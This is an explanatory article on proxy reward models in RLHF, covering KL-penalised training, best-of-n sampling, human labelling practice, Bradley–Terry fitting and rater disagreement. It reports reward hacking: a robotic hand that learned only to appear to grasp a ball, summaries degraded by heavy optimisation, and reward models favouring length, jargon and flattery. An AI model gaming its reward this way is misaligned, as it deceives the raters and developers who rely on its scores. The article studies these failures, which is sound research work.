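# Proxy reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback: what is gained in scale and lost in fidelity

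## What a reward model stands in for, and why it is needed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it where quality is easy to recognise but hard to define, as with a helpful answer or a faithful summary. People judge a limited number of outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The reward model then scores the much larger number of outputs that training requires. Developers have trained assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude this way.

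A program can judge the results of some tasks, for example by running tests on a piece of code or comparing a mathematical answer with the known one. Many other tasks have results that no program can check. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, call these tasks "fuzzy", and their examples include alignment research, diplomacy and moral philosophy.

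### The training loop

A language model writes its response to a prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to many different responses, some more likely than others. The *policy* is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over these responses. The *reward* is a number assigned to a finished response.

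Training goes round a loop. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, something scores each response, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become likelier and low-scoring ones rarer. The policy, now slightly different, writes the next batch. Ye and Benton give a simple approximation for one step. The probability of response y to prompt x changes by

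Δπ(y|x) ≈ η · π(y|x) · A(x, y)

where π is the policy, η is a small step size, and A, the "advantage", measures how far the response's score lies above or below the policy's average for that prompt. Adding ten points to every score would change nothing, since only differences between responses to the same prompt count. The formula also has no term for quality. A response that scores well for a bad reason becomes likelier just as fast as one that deserves its score.

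### Why people cannot supply every score

Ye and Benton trained one model to write 1,000-word short stories and another to write 1,000-word plans for alignment experiments, using a stronger language model in place of the human expert. When this stand-in scored every output, strong gains took on the order of 100,000 scores, which they consider impractical for real training. If a person needed five minutes to read and score each story, 100,000 scores would take about 8,300 hours, or some four years of full-time work, for a single run. A second run with different settings would need new scores because it would produce different stories.

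Enough money might cover the raters' hours, but timing is a harder problem because nobody can score a response before the policy has written it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and each main run used a million scored summaries. For their larger model, these came in batches of 256, so human raters would have had to score about 3,900 batches, one after another, while the training hardware sat idle.

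They instead collected 64,832 comparisons, in each of which a labeller read two summaries of a post and picked the better one. Even this took thousands of labeller hours. A reward model trained on such comparisons then supplied the million scores, about fifteen for every human judgement, and could supply a million more for the next run without further human labelling. The summaries improved. Labellers preferred those of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size, trained only to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43%. Greater length explains only a little of the advantage.

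### The chain from people to proxy

Human ratings are an imperfect record of what people want, even before a reward model is trained on them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) cites a robotic hand that learned from human feedback only to *appear* to grasp a ball, which was enough to satisfy the people rating it.

The reward model stands in for human raters. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, and it is trained so that the difference between two responses' numbers predicts which one a person would choose, usually under the Bradley–Terry model. If the trusted judge is a large, slow reward model, a scarce expert, or a language model that charges by the word, developers can train a faster or less expensive model to imitate that judge and optimise against the imitation. They can also replace the human raters with a language model.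 In that case, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, the training target is a compression of one model's approximation of human values, and the signal inherits that model's blind spots. Each added stand-in makes scores easier to obtain but can introduce more error.

The phrase "proxy reward model" has two uses. Some papers, such as *Targeting Misalignment* (2025), apply it to any learned reward model, because every reward model stands in for people. Others reserve it for a model trained to imitate another judge, as Ye and Benton do with their stand-ins for the expert. A diagram by Gao and colleagues shows both uses. In ordinary RLHF, their proxy stands in for human labellers, but in their experiments it stands in for a large, fixed reward model that replaces the labellers.

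From here on, a *proxy reward model* is a model whose score a policy is trained to increase, as a substitute for a more trusted judgement. That judgement is the *gold standard*, and it can come from people, a large reward model or a strong language model. A reward model fitted directly to human ratings is therefore a proxy when a policy is trained against it, and its gold standard is people's judgement.

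### KL divergence and the penalised objective

A policy that climbs a score moves away from the model it started as. The usual measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With π for the trained policy and π₀ for the starting one, it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats, and it is zero when the policy has not changed. Suppose a starting policy splits evenly between two responses. If training shifts the split to 90:10, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. If the trained policy always gives the same response, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats, which is the maximum for this starting policy. Real policies choose among far more responses, so their divergence can be much larger. At 6 nats, a typical response from the trained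 policy is about 400 times more likely than it was under the starting policy.

Developers commonly charge the policy for this movement. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, observe that a whole family of training methods tries, at bottom, to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β is the price of one nat. Stiennon and colleagues put this into practice by subtracting β · log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] from the reward of each summary, and they give two reasons for it. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output. It also keeps the outputs close to those on which the reward model trained, where its scores deserve most trust. A small divergence has the further merit, which Beirami and colleagues stress, of largely preserving the abilities that the starting model already had.

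The objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), where r is the reward. A one-point difference in reward between two responses therefore shifts their relative odds by a factor of exp(1/β). This factor is 2.7 at β = 1, but at β = 0.05, the value in the main summarisation runs, it is exp(20), or nearly half a billion. In that reward model, a one-point gap predicts only that people would prefer the higher-scoring summary 73% of the time. A penalty of ordinary size thus restrains the policy less than one might expect, and how far the policy moves from π₀ depends a good deal on when training stops.

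### Best-of-n sampling

There is a way to optimise against a proxy without any training of the policy. In *best-of-n* sampling the starting policy writes n responses to a prompt, the proxy scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the output. No weights change, but the procedure as a whole acts like a new policy, one that favours whatever the proxy favours, and it has a KL divergence from the starting policy. The standard formula is

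KL(best-of-n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The divergence can be derived by giving each response a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the starting policy's responses that score no higher. A single draw is equally likely to have any rank, while the rank of the best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-n draws, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a rougher explanation, that best-of-n does something like keeping the top 1/n of the distribution, and keeping exactly that fraction would give a divergence of log n.

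| n | KL in nats |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 |
| 16 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

The last row shows why best-of-n suits light optimisation. Taking sixty times as many samples adds about four nats, and the model would have to generate all 60,000 responses for every user request.

For years researchers treated the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely responses. Its true divergence can never exceed 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 1.8 at n = 16 and keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when each response is so rare that n draws are unlikely to contain the same one twice. Long free-form answers usually meet that condition, but answers to a yes-or-no question do not.

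Within a single method, KL divergence is a good measure of how much the proxy has been optimised, but Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare methods. They found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n to achieve a comparable amount of optimisation. A policy can change in ways that have nothing to do with the reward, and those changes also add to the divergence.

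### Goodhart's law and two kinds of fidelity

Optimizing hard against a proxy is subject to Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* credits that wording to Hoskin in 1996. The economist Charles Goodhart's own version was that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone relies on them for control.

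In the simplest case, the proxy's score is true quality plus random error. Choosing the highest-scoring of many responses then favours both good responses and lucky ones. Gao and colleagues derive a formula by which half of the apparent gain is error if quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. Quality still rises in this case, but less than the score does. For optimisation to make responses worse, something more than this random error is needed, and Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If the longer answer was always the better one in the human comparisons, the reward model learns that longer is always better, and a policy trained against it will keep lengthening its answers well past the point where any reader benefits.

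A reward signal therefore needs two separate checks of its *fidelity*, meaning its agreement with human judgement. One uses ordinary outputs, sampled without regard to their score. The other uses optimised outputs, which were selected for their high scores or come from a policy trained to achieve them. Good agreement on ordinary outputs does not guarantee good agreement on optimised ones, which are what users will read.

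Stiennon and colleagues measured both. They took some pairs of summaries from their 6.7-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning, and others after they had trained it against the reward model. They then checked how often various judges agreed with a labeller about which summary in a pair was better. ROUGE, in the last row, is an older automatic metric that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary.

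| Agreement with a labeller | Before optimisation | After optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model (6.7B) | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| Another labeller | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% |

The reward model's agreement with labellers fell by seven points, and ROUGE's fell to chance. Labellers' agreement with one another also fell by about ten points (the later figure is uncertain by about six), so the reward model's drop should not be attributed entirely to Goodhart's law. Two summaries from the same well-trained policy are among the hardest pairs for both people and models to tell apart. Before blaming a proxy whose agreement falls during training, researchers need to know how far people's agreement has fallen on the same outputs.

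Comparing pairs from a single policy can also miss a proxy's errors, because the proxy could rank two bloated summaries in the right order while overrating both. The researchers caught this failure by comparing optimised summaries with the human-written references. Labellers liked the summaries better after light optimisation against an earlier version of the reward model, but heavy optimisation made them like the summaries less, until the model's scores ran opposite to human preference.

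## Collecting human ratings

Anyone building a reward model must first collect human judgements, which means deciding what to ask, whom to ask and how many people should judge the same output. A fixed budget forces trade-offs among these decisions. In an hour, a rater can make hundreds of quick choices or write a handful of careful critiques, and collecting a second opinion on one output uses time that could go to a first opinion on another.

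### Choices, scores and critiques

In a pairwise choice, the rater sees two outputs side by side and picks the better one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this format to train agents that controlled simulated robots or played Atari games, because they found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. On the robot tasks, where the size of the true reward varied widely, models trained on comparisons also did better than models fitted to the exact reward values. On the Atari games, neither format was consistently better.

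A choice between two outputs carries at most one bit of information. It doesn't record how much better the winner was or whether both outputs were poor. Ranking several outputs at once makes better use of the rater's reading time, because ordering four responses settles six pairs and ordering nine settles 36. Many of those pairs follow from the others, so a full ranking of nine responses, which has 362,880 possible orders, holds about 18 bits rather than 36. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, collected such rankings for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Their reward model overfitted when they shuffled the pairs together as if each were a separate observation, so they had to process all the pairs from one prompt as a unit.

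Numerical scores put every output on a common scale, so they can show that both members of a pair are bad. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers score some summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, with a written description of what a 1, a 4 and a 7 meant. Even with such descriptions, one rater's 5 may be another's 3. The format also partly determines which preference gets measured, so scores and choices can produce different winners. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) describes pairs in which one response won when people compared the two side by side, but the other scored higher when people rated each alone. People who compared two responses noticed that one was dull or slightly unnatural, while people who scored a correct response often remarked only that it followed the instruction.

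Unlike a choice or a score, a written critique can name what is wrong with a response, so critiques are valuable later for training a proxy. They are less reliable as a record of why annotators chose as they did. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators justified their preferences in writing, and a language model sorted the justifications by the factors they mentioned. About 90% cited helpfulness, correctness or related factors and only 5.9% cited style, although earlier studies had found that style substantially affects human judgement. The guidelines had told annotators to concentrate on substance, so the justifications may partly reflect what annotators thought they were supposed to care about.

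The time a judgement takes depends at least as much on the material as on the format. Christiano and colleagues' raters needed three to five seconds to choose between two video clips, each one or two seconds long. For pairs of chatbot responses, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives a range of ten seconds to five minutes. In *PlaylistEval* (2026), three people judged each of 152 pairs of answers to questions about very long videos, which took 87 hours in all, or about 11 minutes per judgement. All of these judgements were simple choices, and writing a critique would add to the time.

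### Three early labelling efforts

| Study | Material | Volume | Time, cost or staff | Check on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Pairs of short clips | 700 comparisons per robot task, 5,500 per Atari game | 30 minutes to 5 hours per task; about $36 for 5,000 labels | Comparison with error-free synthetic labels |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Pairs of summaries | 64,832 comparisons | Thousands of hours | Labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time |
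| Ouyang and colleagues | Rankings of 4 to 9 responses | 33,000 prompts, roughly 200,000 pairs or more | About 40 contractors | Labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time |

The labels that Christiano and colleagues collected in 2017 cost under a cent each at the US minimum wage. The computing for an Atari run cost about $25, nearly as much as the labels. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. For the Atari games, the researchers could also generate error-free labels from the score and compare them with human ones. On most games, training on human labels worked about as well as training on synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often matched training on 40% fewer synthetic labels. They suspected that the gap came from mistakes, inconsistency between contractors and the uneven pace of labelling. They also found that people have to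 keep labelling as the policy changes. When all the labels were collected at the start, one Pong player learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to very long rallies.

Stiennon and colleagues were responding to an earlier project in which labellers were satisfied with summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. They therefore paid by the hour, trained each labeller on a shared set of summaries, explaining their own choices, and kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Before seeing the original post, a labeller wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that a reader of the post would miss. The labeller then compared the summaries on a nine-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was. To measure agreement, the researchers drew 10% to 20% of each labeller's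 questions from a common pool. On one subset, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73%.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues screened applicants with a test that included agreement with the researchers' rankings, using a loose cut-off of 75%. A separate group who had not taken the test agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened labellers did, 77% against 73%. The researchers also asked labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The ratings therefore reflect the researchers' priorities as well as the labellers', as Ouyang and colleagues point out.

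For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and vetted them by spot-checking their writing rather than their choices between responses. It gathered about 160,000 comparisons. In the last phase, it retrained and redeployed its models roughly every week so that raters saw up-to-date outputs. Crowdworkers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time. The crowdworkers often preferred responses containing broken web links, which they could have caught with a few seconds of checking.

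### What 73% agreement means

Two people choosing by coin flip would agree half the time, so 73% is well short of consensus. Suppose first that every pair has a right answer, which each rater finds with probability p. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 73% when p is about 0.84. Each rater then errs on roughly one pair in six. Adding raters would reduce the errors, since a majority of three would be right 93% of the time.

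Now suppose that nobody errs, but that for every pair of responses, 84% of people sincerely prefer one and 16% the other. Two people drawn at random agree 73% of the time, and a majority of three sides with the larger camp 93% of the time. These rates are the same as when labelers err 16% of the time, but here the minority label accurately reflects what some users want, and outvoting it discards information. If each item has only one label, nobody can see which items people disagree about, let alone why.

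The summarisation data suggest that labellers disagree both because they make mistakes and because they have different priorities. On comparisons with enough labels, taking the most common answer of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, close to the 78% that either explanation predicts. Researchers who discussed a comparison reached about 95% agreement, which suggests that they had overlooked things or applied different criteria, though colleagues may also defer to one another. But seven labellers split four to three over two summaries of a post about wedding planning. One covered more of the post but contained an inaccuracy, and the other was accurate but missed the point. More careful reading would not settle how to weigh accuracy against coverage.

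Agreement also falls when outputs are hard to tell apart, as with the optimised summaries. Across the same project, it ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest pairs.

### Repeated ratings

Collecting several ratings of the same item makes it possible to divide up the disagreement. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, write rater j's score for item i as the item's quality plus an error:

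Y_ij = J_i + η_ij

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from the items:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + error variance)

An ICC of 1 means all raters give an item the same score, and an ICC of 0 means the scores carry no information about the items. The calculation needs at least two ratings per item. In this invented example, raters A and B score four stories from 1 to 7, and so do raters C and D.

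| Story | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 5 |

Within each pair of raters, the two scores for a story always differ by two points, which gives a variance of 2. The average scores for the stories are 3, 4, 5 and 6, with a variance of 1.67. Averaging two ratings halves the error variance from 2 to 1, so error accounts for 1 of that 1.67 and differences between the stories account for the other 0.67. The ICC is 0.67 / (0.67 + 2), or 0.25, both for A and B and for C and D.

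The two pairs of raters have the same figure for very different reasons. B rates each story two points higher than A does, so they would agree on all six pairwise choices between stories. C and D are equally generous on average but would agree on only three of the six choices, no better than chance. One reason to prefer pairwise choices is that they remove differences in generosity, but they don't remove disagreements about particular items.

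To find out whether C and D are careless or have different tastes, the researcher asks each of them to score the same stories again some days later. Suppose each rater's new scores correlate with their own old ones at 0.65. Then 65% of the variance is stable within a person. Only 25% is common to both people, so 40% is personal taste and the remaining 35% is inconsistency. (A real estimate would need far more than four stories.)

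People often disagree with their own earlier ratings. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants repeat 75 comparisons of chatbot responses after three days, and they chose the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had first called one response much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. Fixed differences in taste cannot explain these reversals, so inconsistency probably accounts for much of the disagreement between people too. However, the sample is small, and judging how an assistant uses its memories of a user may be unusually difficult. The study used only the strong preferences to test its models. For training, Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still worth including.

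Averaging helps in proportion to how poor a single rating is. The average of k ratings has a reliability of

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

so an ICC of 0.25 rises to 0.5 with three raters and to 0.8 with twelve. Both OpenAI teams nevertheless bought one label for most comparisons, because three labels per comparison would have meant a third as many comparisons for the same money. Evaluation calls for more repetition. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) calculates how many raters per item a reliable comparison between systems needs. Modelling how individual raters behave across items raised the best number from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another. A sensible compromise for training is to label most items once and a shared subset several times.

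### What labels cost now, and what experts add

*Skywork-Reward-V2* puts the cost of a human-labelled pair at $0.10 to $0.70, many times the 2017 figure. Fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, and the work lasted about nine months. At those prices, getting the million scores in one of Stiennon and colleagues' training runs from people would cost $100,000 to $700,000. The long judgements in *PlaylistEval* cost more, about $1.60 each at an average wage of $8.23 an hour.

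The advertised price of crowdsourced labels doesn't include the cost of labels that researchers discard. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers judged whether "they" referred to one person or several, at $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers had to disregard 23 of the 41 workers, which raised the price to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students cost $68.75 and were more accurate. Bad work is easy to spot in a task like this, which has right answers, but harder to spot in preference ratings, where a careless worker can look like someone with unusual taste.

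Some recent datasets report very high agreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) contains 40,476 samples, more than half of them from specialists in science, programming or particular languages. It reports a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper credits strict recruitment, but outlying annotations and samples with high disagreement had also been removed, so the figure describes only the remaining data. *PlaylistEval* reports agreement of 0.78 on a similar scale, but each of its pairs was designed so that one answer should win.

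Experts can still disagree about questions that involve values. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists used a shared rubric to score 360 chatbot responses to mental-health prompts on eight factors. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as the minimum acceptable level. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad response does the most damage. Some of the disagreement arose because one psychiatrist consistently scored higher than another, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Asking them to compare responses instead of scoring each one would remove part of that difference. But interviews showed that the psychiatrists also had different, coherent ideas of good care. One put safety first,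 another put keeping the patient engaged first, and the third gave more weight to cultural context. Adding more psychiatrists would make the average score more stable, but the average still wouldn't represent any one psychiatrist's considered view.

### Raters who use AI

Crowdworkers can now pass their tasks to a language model. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-written responses. The rate was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that less experienced researchers miss some cases. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers use AI for writing tasks. The most common warning signs were an AI-like style and suspiciously quick completion, but neither proves that a worker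 used AI. Nine respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

Reward-model training data bought as human judgement may partly be a language model's judgement. Openly offering raters AI suggestions has a similar effect. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled subjective material, some of them after seeing a model's suggested labels. The suggestions did not make them faster, but did make them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. Grading the model against these assisted labels raised its accuracy score on some categories by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

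A click on "response A", unlike a written critique, leaves no text to inspect for signs that the rater used a language model. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical check for such cases. It measures how strongly workers' answers correlate with one another after accounting for a language model's labels for the same items. If two workers agree in ways that the model's labels do not predict, they have probably both looked at the items. A worker who merely copies the model scores poorly. The check works only where several people have labelled the same items.

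## Fitting a reward model to human comparisons

A comparison dataset records which of two responses a person preferred, but reinforcement learning requires a score for a single response that nobody has compared with another. A reward model trained on the comparisons provides that score.

### Turning a language model into a scorer

Developers start from a pretrained language model, because tens of thousands of comparisons would be far too few to teach a network English. The model turns each token of the text into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and a final layer converts that list into a probability for every possible next token. Developers replace this layer with a much smaller one, which multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a weight and adds the results into a single number. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that they usually read this number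 at the last token, when the network has processed the prompt and the whole response.

The new layer begins with random weights, so its first scores mean nothing. Training on the comparisons adjusts both the new layer and the language model beneath it. Stiennon and colleagues went through their data only once. They trained between three and ten copies of each reward model and kept the one that did best on validation data, because the order of the data and the random starting weights both affected the result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a range of 350 million to 70 billion parameters for reward models. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model of 6 billion parameters even for a policy of 175 billion, because it used less computing and because reward models of the larger size could be unstable in training.

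### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

Nobody tells the network what score a response deserves, so training needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual rule is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. If responses A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

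The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of three points gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the reward scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

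loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the network gives A a reward of 1.2 and B a reward of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)), or 69%. The loss is −log 0.69, about 0.37, if the labeller chose A, and −log 0.31, about 1.17, if the labeller chose B. A network that gave every response the same reward would have a loss of 0.69 on every pair.

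Training averages this loss over the dataset and adjusts the weights to reduce it, which pushes the chosen response's reward up and the rejected one's down. The strength of the push is 1 − σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), the probability the model gave to the rejected response being preferred. In the example, it is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 0.69 if the labeller chose B. Pairs that the model already predicts correctly and confidently hardly change the weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

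Mistaken labels can therefore have a large effect on the model. When the model is confident in the better response but the labeller clicked on the other one, the push is close to its maximum of 1. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. The predicted probability then never exceeds 95%, and the loss from a mistaken label on a pair scored ten points apart falls from 10 to about 3.

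The formula also extends to choices among more than two responses. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), labellers picked the best of four responses. The predicted chance that they would pick a given response was e raised to its reward, divided by the sum of that quantity over all four.

### Why the scores have no natural zero

Adding 100 to both rewards in the example gives 101.2 and 100.4. The gap is still 0.8, so the probability and the loss are unchanged, and no comparison can show which pair of numbers is right. The offset can also differ between prompts, because people only compare responses to the same prompt. If a poem scores 3 and a recipe scores 2, that does not show that the poem is the better response to its prompt. This is not a problem for policy training, which depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt,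 but it is a problem for a developer who builds a dataset by keeping every response that scores above 2.

Developers therefore choose which score counts as zero. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their labellers' demonstrations. A positive score then means, roughly, that a response is better than the average human-written example.

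A one-point gap in reward corresponds to a 73% preference for the higher-scoring output. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards to have a variance of 1 on the starting model's outputs, so a one-point gap no longer corresponded to fixed odds, and a given KL penalty β restrained the policy more or less than it did before.

### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

Researchers measure a reward model's accuracy on comparisons held out from training by counting how often it gives the higher score to the response the person chose.

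| Test comparisons | Reward model agrees with a labeller | Labellers agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries from a 1.3B model | 70.8% | 68.6% |
| News summaries, after training only on Reddit | 66.5% | 66.9% |
| InstructGPT, labellers who supplied training data | 72.4% | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT, labellers left out of training | 69.6% | 72.6% |

The first two rows come from Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter reward model. For the last two, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was about three points lower on the fifth group, which suggests that a little of what the model learned was specific to the labellers it was trained on.

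The reward models seem to predict a labeller's choices about as well as another person does, but agreement between people is not necessarily the limit on a model's accuracy. Each labeller's choices include slips and personal tastes that nobody else can predict, so a model that has averaged over many labellers may predict one labeller's choice better than a second labeller does. How much better depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. If every pair splits people 84 to 16, as in the earlier example, a model that always sided with the majority would be right 84% of the time. If instead 46% of pairs were unanimous and the rest were toss-ups, labellers would still agree 73% of the time, but no model could be right more often than that.

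The summarisation data look more like the first case. On the summaries in the first row, the pooled verdict of three or more labellers matched another labeller's choice 74.4% of the time, compared with 68.6% for a single labeller. If the disputed pairs were all toss-ups, pooling could not have helped. The reward model is about as good as one labeller, or slightly better, but not as good as a small panel. It matched the researchers' own choices 78.0% of the time, compared with 77.7% for a single labeller and 84.4% for the panel, though these figures have margins of error of two to four points.

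Other tests suggest that the model responded to meaning as well as surface features. When labellers made minimal edits to improve a summary, the model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the researchers swapped who did what in a summary, the model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time.

### The effect of more data and larger models

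Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. If those trends continued, gaining five points from data alone would take about 23 times as many comparisons, or some 1.5 million, which would cost between $150,000 and $1 million at recent prices. Gaining five points from size alone would take a model about seven times as large.

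Better data can outweigh model size. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes eight reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 26 million pairs that people and AI judges had selected from a pool of 40 million. On average across seven benchmarks, the 1.7-billion-parameter version beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model. The 8-billion version ranked first among open reward models on all seven. Stiennon and colleagues had far less data to spare, with 64,000 pairs, and found that filtering it mostly hurt accuracy. Leaving out the labellers who agreed least with others did not help either.

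The Skywork benchmarks include tests of factual correctness, safety and resistance to stylistic tricks, where one response is meant to be right. A model can rank high on them without predicting an ordinary labeller's choice much more than 73% of the time. *WorldPM* (2025) found that scale affects the ability to identify the right response and the ability to predict preferences differently. Its models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, learned from about 15 million preferences from public forums. They got steadily better at detecting deceptive responses as data and model size increased, but only the larger models improved at judging responses to questions with definite answers. There was no such trend on tests of subjective preference, where the labels came from a limited number of people or AI judges, perhaps because more votes from strangers don't reveal what a particular small group likes.

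### Differences between raters

A trained reward model scores a response in a single pass through the network, and a developer can generate as many scores as the hardware allows. It also always gives the same text the same score, whereas people often reverse their earlier choices.

The drawback of this convenience is that one reward score has to represent everybody's preferences. Suppose 60% of people prefer a blunt answer to some question and 40% prefer a gentle one. The best-fitting reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. The model would learn the same gap if every person leaned slightly towards bluntness and chose it 60% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) cites a proof that choices between two responses are not, in general, enough to identify the types of rater who made them, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses.

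Policy training then magnifies the majority's lead. At β = 0.05, the small reward gap of 0.405 multiplies the odds of the blunt answer by exp(0.405/0.05), or about 3,300. If the starting policy gave both answers equally often, the trained policy would give the blunt one almost every time, even though the reward model correctly predicted that 40% of people prefer the other.

Sometimes no set of scores fits the comparisons. Suppose one rater ranks three responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, yet two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No three scores can reproduce this cycle. The Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward, so it predicts that 50% of raters will prefer the first response in each of these pairs, when the true figure is 67%. Raheja and Pochhi point out that such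 cycles can also arise when different qualities decide different comparisons.

### Length, agreement and other shortcuts

A comparison records which response won but not why. The network can therefore lower its loss by rewarding any feature that tends to accompany good answers, such as length, formatting or technical terms. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) gives this as the likely source of reward models' bias toward length, lists, jargon and flattery. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists bold text, extra paragraphs and exclamation marks (as in "Sure!") among the features that can inflate reward.

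Stiennon and colleagues measured the effect of length by sorting the edits that improved a summary into those that lengthened it and those that shortened it.

| Share of improving edits preferred | By the 6.7B reward model | By people |
|---|---|---|
| Edit made the summary longer | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| Edit made the summary shorter | 66.0% | 76.2% |

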